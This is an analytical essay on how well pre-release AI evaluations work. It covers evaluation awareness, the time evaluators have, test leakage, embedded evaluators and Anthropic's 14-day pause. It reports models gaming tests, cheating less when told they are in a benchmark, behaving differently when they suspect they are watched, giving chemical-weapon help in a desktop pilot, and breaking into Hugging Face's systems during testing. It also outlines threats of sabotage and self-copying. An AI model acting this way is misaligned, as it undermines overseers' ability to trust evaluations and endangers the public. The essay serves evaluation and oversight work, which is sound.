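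To find out whether awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness. Anthropic weakened several internal signals linked to being tested. Weakening one of them made Opus 4.6 moderately more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions, but its rates of blackmail and research sabotage stayed near zero. Results for other models are also mixed. Removing thoughts about being tested from o3's reasoning nearly doubled its covert misbehaviour, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment on models with public weights in which adding or removing such thoughts had small effects at most.

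The effect may be growing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an easy way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark cut the rate to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it tentative, but it suggests that a cheating test that is obviously a test could now miss most of the cheating.

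Anthropic's own figures for the closely related Mythos 5.2 are harder to use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not report whether those choices were better or worse than they would have been otherwise, so outsiders can't tell how far to discount its results. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

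### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the release, and miclchen notes that Apollo had less time than that for testing. Apollo's staff saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model very often stated that it thought it was being tested.

Tests like Apollo's give a model an opportunity to deceive or sabotage and record whether it takes it. If the model behaves well and also writes that this looks like a test, it may be well aligned, or it may be behaving well because of the test. Suppose evaluators start out 90% confident that a model is aligned, and that an aligned model passes 99% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 40% of the time, a pass raises their confidence to about 96%. If a misaligned model that recognises the test would pass 95% of the time,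 their confidence stays at about 90%. Repeating the test hardly helps, because the model would pass again for the same reason. (A failure would still have been informative, since a model that misbehaves when it suspects a test is unlikely to be safer without one.)

Apollo judged that it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in their summary that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

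The summary doesn't describe the missing experiments. They might have included more realistic scenarios, which Apollo could have started building before it had the model. They might also have included editing the model's reasoning or weakening its internal signals, as Anthropic did, but Apollo would have needed deeper access as well as more time to do that.

AISI did report findings on the same model, with a caveat about evaluation awareness. The model remarked on being tested far less often in AISI's scenarios, although it could often recognise them as tests when asked. Apollo's refusal seems the better response to its own results, because many readers would have taken a report of "no misalignment found" as reassurance, even though it would have been true.

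High evaluation awareness hasn't always stopped Apollo Research from assessing a model. Its *Scheming research* lists a May 2026 assessment of Meta's Muse Spark, which had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had yet observed. In July, Apollo reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. Such a comparison is easier to support than a claim that a model is safe, as long as the models recognise the tests about equally often and react in the same way.

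### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A test can also go out of date because people have started using models in a new way. Anthropic's main misuse audit of Opus 4.6 used text, but a small pilot also gave the model a simulated desktop with a word processor and a spreadsheet program. In the pilot, the model wrote detailed instructions for making mustard gas in a spreadsheet, and in another case helped with the accounts of what was clearly meant to be a criminal gang. Such behaviour was absent or much rarer in the text-only tests. Opus 4.5 gave similar results in the same pilot, so the text tests had probably missed the problem in that model too.

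A better scaffold can overturn a result in the same way, even if the model hasn't changed. On one of Anthropic's automated research tests, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. None of the 16 employees Anthropic surveyed thought the model could replace a junior researcher with current or near-future tools, but some thought it could with a powerful enough scaffold.

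Models also work for longer than many tests allow. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can summarise its earlier work when its context window fills up and then continue, a process called compaction. Apollo included runs with compaction in its assessment. Evaluators who stop a test before the first summary can't find out, for example, whether the model still follows a safety instruction after it.

Teams of agents cause a similar problem. In Anthropic's BrowseComp results, a team of agents scored 86.6%, compared with 83.7% for the best single agent. A team can also divide a harmful job into parts that look innocent, and a test that examines one agent's transcript at a time would miss the harm.

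Evaluators have also tended to assume that the model can't affect its own test. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software that was testing it. They thought the risk was small because they had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model, but warned that teams in a hurry may accept code they don't fully understand. External evaluators could reduce this risk by using another developer's model to debug the software.

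Harm can also occur before release, so a threat model that starts on release day would miss incidents such as the break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026. In its report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited the uncertainty created by those incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low".

Statistical checks cannot find an outdated assumption. Evaluators have to write their assumptions down and, shortly before a review, compare them with the tools and settings the developer now offers. They can then try a few cases by hand wherever the two differ. Anthropic's desktop pilot was small but enough to reveal the gap.

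### Remedies and their costs

Private questions are the best protection against memorised answers, but outsiders can't check them. FutureHouse could find the errors in *Humanity's Last Exam* because the questions were public. If a private test has a faulty answer key, the evaluators may never learn of it, and a developer that gets an alarming score can't tell whether the tasks were broken. Evaluators can publish a sample of the questions and let a few independent experts inspect the full set in confidence. A gap between scores on the published and private parts may then reveal a leak, though it can have other causes, as it did when METR left its public tasks out of its time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6.

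Keeping a test secret does little to prevent evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise the style of a test it has never seen. More realistic scenarios work better but take longer to build.

Replacing some of the questions after each review limits the damage from any one leak. The replacements need the same checks and human baselines as the originals. At METR's rates, timing people on ten new eight-hour tasks could cost $32,000 to $64,000 in base pay.

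Replacing questions also makes it harder to compare models over time. Suppose evaluators draw two sets of 100 questions from the same pool, and the success rates on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.3. The average difficulty of the two sets will typically differ by about

0.3 × √(2/100) ≈ 0.04,

or 4 percentage points, which could look like progress between models. Evaluators can correct for this by running older models on the new set, if the developers still offer them. They can also keep some questions in every version as anchors and use the scores on those to put the versions on one scale. But the anchors have the longest exposure. If they leak, a new model does too well on them, and evaluators will wrongly conclude that its ability has risen or that the other new questions are unusually hard.

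Generated variants, such as paraphrases or tasks with changed details, take less work than new questions, but they can suggest a leak that didn't happen or miss one that did. Xiao and Cheng found that paraphrasing one test, HellaSwag, lowered scores by about 21 points even for models with no deliberate contamination. Without those models for comparison, they would have reported widespread contamination that wasn't there. When a model had trained on the paraphrases, the comparison missed the leak completely, but newly written questions exposed it with a gap of 33 points. For agent tasks, someone also has to update the solution and the scoring program for each variant and check that both still work.

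An expiry date forces evaluators to stop relying on a test that they would otherwise keep out of habit. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) supports this, arguing that how much a test reveals depends on its age and exposure as well as its difficulty. But age is only a rough guide, because a private test that nobody has used may be sound after a year, and a leaked test is compromised the same day. It makes more sense to treat the date as a deadline and retire the test earlier if someone publishes it, if evaluators run it on a server that stores data, or if the developer adds a tool that it doesn't cover. Evaluators then have to pay for a replacement while the old test may still be partly useful, and they should run both on the same models before switching so that the results remain comparable.

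Publishing an expired test lets outsiders check the old results, though too late to influence the release. It also gives future models more material about what tests look like. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes that developers remove descriptions of specific evaluations from their training data. Cam acknowledges that the case for this is still mostly conceptual. Evaluators would also have to rely on every developer to do the filtering.

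## How far advance preparation can shorten the review

Even a sound, up-to-date test saves review time only if someone would otherwise have had to build it during the review. The argument that preparation shortens reviews has four premises: building tests causes much of the delay, building them doesn't require the new model, the finished tests are still valid when the model arrives, and the remaining work fits into a shorter window.

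### Testing the premises

Developers don't wait months for outsiders to build a test, so an evaluator without one ready usually reports on time with a weaker test or gives no verdict. Building a test would delay the review if evaluators insisted on a new one, because the work would take up most of the project. METR's figure of one to two weeks for measuring a time horizon applies when the tasks already exist. For experienced evaluators, more preparation therefore mainly improves what they can learn in a fixed number of days.

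Building tests in advance does not remove every delay. Axios reports that larger tests use ever more computing power, and evaluators have to pay for that again with each model. An evaluator with an excellent library of tests still needs the developer's permission to use it.

The claim that builders don't need the new model holds up best, apart from the few faults that only the new model will expose.

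Finished tests may not stay valid, especially in programming and hacking. Models' time horizons (the length of the tasks they can complete) are doubling about every 3.6 months, so a suite built for today's models can be too easy by the time evaluators use it. The networking and security company Cisco had this problem in July 2026. It told Axios it had built a new internal test for its own security models because it had no better way to measure them.

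Evaluators can fix most problems with their evaluations before access begins, provided they notice the problems by then. METR, for instance, revised its evaluation suite between reviews. When evaluators discover a fault during a review, they lose days of access.

Whether the remaining work can be finished in time depends on how long it takes and how much time the developer allows, as the following example shows.

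### An illustrative schedule

The durations below are invented. They describe one team that builds and runs a new set of agent tests, one step at a time. The second column assumes that the team starts building only when it gets access to the model. The last column assumes that rehearsal prevents every restart, which is optimistic.

| Step | Nothing prepared | Tests built in advance | Tests built and fully rehearsed |
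|---|---|---|---|
| Building and checking the tests | 80 days | 0 | 0 |
| Set-up and elicitation | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Runs | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Restarts after faults | 3 days | 3 days | 0 |
| Reading transcripts and judging results | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Total working days after access | 92 | 12 | 9 |

Preparation shortens the review from 92 days to 12, a cut of 87%, and a rehearsal can shorten it to nine at best. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, which is enough for the nine-day schedule but not the 12-day one, so a rehearsal can determine whether a team finishes. Either schedule would fit into the EU's 20 business days, but a team with only the three working days that the UK's AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6 would have to run fewer tests.

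The saving looks smaller for a team that already has tests. Its review would not have taken 92 days, so preparing in advance can save only the three days of restarts and the time for any repairs it would otherwise have made during the review.

The table also assumes that nothing in the results calls for new work. Suppose that, with probability p, the team finds something it had not planned for, and needs another 15 working days to design and run an experiment. The model might cheat in a new way on the longest tasks, for example, so that the team has to close the loophole and test it again. The expected length of a prepared review is then

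12 + 15p

working days. It passes 20 days when p exceeds 8/15, or about 0.53.

A team that expects a surprise in three reviews out of ten should also expect to miss a 20-day deadline in three out of ten, even though its average review takes 16.5 days. Reviews without a surprise take 12 working days, while those with one take 27, which is seven too many. The chance of missing the deadline is therefore p, the chance of a surprise.

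A planner should also look at the worst case, because finishing late does more harm than finishing early does good. Finishing eight days early saves the developer some staff time and perhaps a few days' delay, but if the team finishes seven days late, the developer decides about release without the result. The late reviews are also the ones in which the model did something unexpected, which is when the developer most needs the evaluators' findings.

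Nobody has published how often reviews need unplanned experiments, but several reviews in 2026 did need them. Apollo Research would have needed substantial new experiments to assess Opus 4.6, METR could not get a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much, and Claude Mythos 5 was too strong for METR's hardest software tasks. Evaluators are more likely to write about reviews that went wrong, so we can't estimate a rate from these cases, but they make it hard to believe that p is only a few per cent.

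A perfect rehearsal shortens the worst case from 27 days to 24. Building environments that are easy to change might cut the extra experiment from 15 days to eight, which alone would bring the total to 20. The team could also start reading transcripts on day six, as soon as the first runs finish, and begin the experiment the next day while other staff handle the restarts and the remaining transcripts. A 15-day experiment would then end on day 21, and an eight-day one on day 14. Starting early takes more people, and it works only if the surprise shows up in the first transcripts.

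### The UK institute's experience

AISI's first year fits the general pattern. Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, write that the institute spent thousands of hours building its test suites and could afterwards run several testing exercises at once, "quickly and rigorously", on models from different developers. It evaluated 16 models that year. For comparison, four people working eight hours a day for the 80 days in the example would put in 2,560 hours, or 160 hours for each of 16 models.

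This supports the argument only weakly. It is the institute's own account of its success, and it doesn't give the length of any review or compare reviews from before and after the suites existed. Some of the 16 models may already have been public, so the institute could have tested them without a deadline.

The three-day test of Opus 4.6 is better evidence because its length is known. Preparation made that short review possible, but the review was still not thorough.

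### Vaccines authorised before the pandemic

European regulators have used a similar approach for pandemic flu vaccines. Before the pandemic strain exists, a manufacturer can make a "mock-up" vaccine with a stand-in strain, test it in people and get it authorised. When a pandemic begins, the manufacturer replaces the stand-in with the pandemic strain, and regulators mainly review what has changed.

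GlaxoSmithKline's Pandemrix was one of these vaccines. The European Commission authorised it in May 2008 with a strain of H5N1 bird flu. On 11 June 2009, the World Health Organization declared a pandemic of H1N1 swine flu. The Commission authorised the H1N1 version of Pandemrix on 29 September, 110 days later, and countries began vaccinating in October. A standard European review of a new medicine can take 210 days, plus pauses while the company answers questions. A review of that length starting in June would have ended after the autumn wave of infections.

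The vaccine makers kept the same manufacturing process and adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response, when the strain changed. In an AI evaluation, the parts that stay the same are the test software, the scoring and the rules for a verdict. The stand-in strain corresponds to the older model on which evaluators rehearse. But the vaccine makers knew which part would change and roughly how, whereas a new AI model can differ from its predecessor in ways nobody anticipated.

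In August 2010, doctors in Sweden and Finland reported a rise in narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, among children and teenagers who had received the Pandemrix vaccine. Researchers at Finland's National Institute for Health and Welfare found that vaccinated people aged 4 to 19 developed narcolepsy about 13 times as often as unvaccinated people, or roughly one extra case for every 16,000 vaccinated people in that age group. England's Health Protection Agency also found a large increase in risk. In July 2011, after about 30 million Europeans had received the vaccine, the European Medicines Agency recommended restricting its use in people under 20.

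A slower authorisation based on trials of ordinary size would very likely have missed the problem too, so the fast route probably wasn't to blame. At one extra case in 16,000, a trial that gave the vaccine to 5,000 young people would have produced 0.3 extra cases on average and none about 73% of the time, and even a single case would have looked like chance.

Scientists still disagree about the cause. One hypothesis is that in some people with a particular gene variant, the immune response to parts of the H1N1 virus also damaged the brain's system for controlling sleep. If so, testing the H5N1 stand-in could not have revealed the danger, because it came from the part of the vaccine that changed. Similarly, evaluators can't discover a new kind of bad behavior by testing older models that don't have it.

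Doctors and health agencies found the link because they kept monitoring the vaccine after it was in use. Evaluators who lose access on release day can't keep monitoring how a model behaves inside the company, and public users see only part of what it does outside.

### Who gets the saved days

Suppose a developer has agreed to a 20-day review and the evaluators can finish in 12. The remaining eight days could go towards an earlier release or deeper testing. Because the developer provides access voluntarily, it usually decides how to use them.

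Releasing earlier gives customers a better model sooner and lets security teams use it to fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them. Charnock and colleagues list staff time and delay as drawbacks of long reviews. A shorter review reduces both, so a developer that would have refused a longer one might agree to 12 days.

The drawback is that developers may give efficient evaluators less time. If evaluators show that they can finish in 12 days, a developer may offer only 12 next time, which leaves no room for unexpected problems. There is no evidence that this explains the short periods of 2026, but evaluators would be wise to publish their worst-case time along with their usual time.

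A flexible deadline could satisfy both sides. In the example, the developer could agree to release the model after 12 days if nothing needs further work, and otherwise to wait until the extra experiment is finished. The team would then always complete its experiment, and at p = 0.3 the average review would take 16.5 days. The average is shorter than a fixed 20-day window as long as p is below 0.53. Both sides have to agree beforehand on what counts as a surprise, or the evaluators could delay a release over something trivial. The developer also has to keep its promise when a surprise makes the wait expensive.

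Deeper testing is the better use of the saved days when the team still has good questions to answer. Eight days would be enough to run a task twelve times instead of six, to explore the model by hand, or to hold a short trial in which each participant works for a day, but the extra time would do little to improve a test that the model has recognised.

### Testing before internal use

METR argued in January 2025 that a powerful model can endanger the public before it is released, whereas both of these uses are based on the assumption that release is when care is needed. Someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and use it without safeguards. Employees could secretly misuse it. The model could also pursue goals its developer never intended, for example by sabotaging further AI research or copying itself out of the company's computers. Tests before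 release come too late to prevent any of this if the company has already been using the model for months.

Crash tests work for cars because the main danger begins when customers start driving them. METR thinks powerful AI is more like research on dangerous pathogens, where the laboratory needs strong security long before there is a product. It wants developers to at least test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It still considers tests before release necessary, since they can prevent harm by outside users.

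Earlier testing doesn't help equally with all three dangers. If a test shows that a model is dangerous, the developer can keep employees from using it, but thieves can still steal the weights for as long as the developer stores them. METR points out that this makes training harder to undo than release. To guard against theft, a developer needs to forecast what the model will be able to do and have good security in place before training it.

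When METR wrote this, the argument was mostly about future models. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks also depend on company procedures that a test of the model alone can't measure, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use.

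Apollo was preparing to work inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The point about timing is still hard to dispute, because nobody can prevent an incident by testing a version of the model that doesn't exist yet.

The breach also shows that testing is a form of internal use with its own dangers. Evaluators who want to test a model earlier should therefore check their isolation and monitoring before they work on making the tests faster.

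Preparation matters more for internal use than for release because developers get less warning. A developer usually plans a release weeks ahead, but its staff could start using a model on the day its training ends. If they have to wait for the tests, each day of testing delays their own work. A developer might accept a 12-day delay but would be unlikely to accept one of 92 days.

### Continuing access

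Evaluators can avoid part of this wait if they have access throughout training. They could connect their software once, try scaffolds on successive checkpoints and learn how the model tends to cheat. Most importantly, they could find surprises sooner. In the example, if they notice something odd in a checkpoint at least 15 working days before training ends, they can finish the extra experiment by then. The final review would take 12 days instead of 27, plus the time needed to check whether the finding still applies to the final model.

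Anthropic has made some progress towards this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

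With this kind of access, evaluators can answer questions that are too large for any short review. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes how the team examined internal performance data for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and surveys of employees, and interviewed about 15 people. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Prepared tasks could not have answered this question in 12 days, because the team needed the company's records and had to interpret them.

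METR's staff could not use all of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models during those 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to state where they depended on the missing evidence, but readers have to trust METR's reading of that evidence.

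Continuing access doesn't guarantee a timely warning either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. It published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. METR may have told Anthropic sooner, but the public learned of the possible crossing too late for it to serve as an early warning.

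Better-prepared tests could shorten that delay, provided they measure what the threshold is about. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A team with on-site access but no tests ready to run would still spend its first months building them.

The arrangement reduces evaluators' independence. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, and they have more to lose if the company ends the arrangement. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. That removes one conflict of interest, but evaluators without equity may still hesitate to risk their access.

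OpenAI has been more cautious. On 16 November 2026, it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

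On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving the capabilities of future models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents this pause as an experiment and a first step towards a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. The law he proposes would start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

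Safety and alignment research may continue during the 14 days if Anthropic considers the model safe for internal use, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). Someone therefore has to judge whether the model is safe at the start of the wait, before any tests on the finished model are complete. The pause delays one important use of the model but can allow other internal uses before outsiders have tested it.

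Fourteen days could still give evaluators useful time. They contain ten working days, so the fully rehearsed review in the example would fit, while the ordinary prepared one would take two days too long. Neither would fit if there was a surprise. A wait of 60 to 90 days contains about 43 to 64 working days, which is enough for the 27-day worst case but not for a team that had to start by building its tests. Even the longest wait that Amodei suggests as a starting point would therefore be enough only if evaluators had prepared.

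The 14-day wait is also fixed. The wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) doesn't require the model to pass any test before the wait ends. If evaluators found something alarming on day nine, they would have to persuade Anthropic to hold the model back longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Evaluators would benefit more from a rule that automatically extended the wait while an agreed follow-up experiment was running than from a few extra days for every model.

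Most of the published criticism concerns the pace of AI progress, not testing. Häggström calls the offer inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly, so 14 days for each would add up to 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more positive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that keeping the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Both estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland recommends a longer wait.

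These critics want time to make AI safe, and two weeks is very little for that. But for an evaluator with finished tests, two weeks could be enough to report before Anthropic's researchers start using the model. The announcement concerns what Anthropic may do with the model, so an outside team would still need access from the first day to benefit.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Evaluators can use a delay before training for model-independent work just as well as a delay afterwards. Six weeks is about 30 working days, which is enough to rehearse an existing suite on a current model, repair what breaks and check that the test environment can't reach the internet, but not enough to build the example's tests from nothing.
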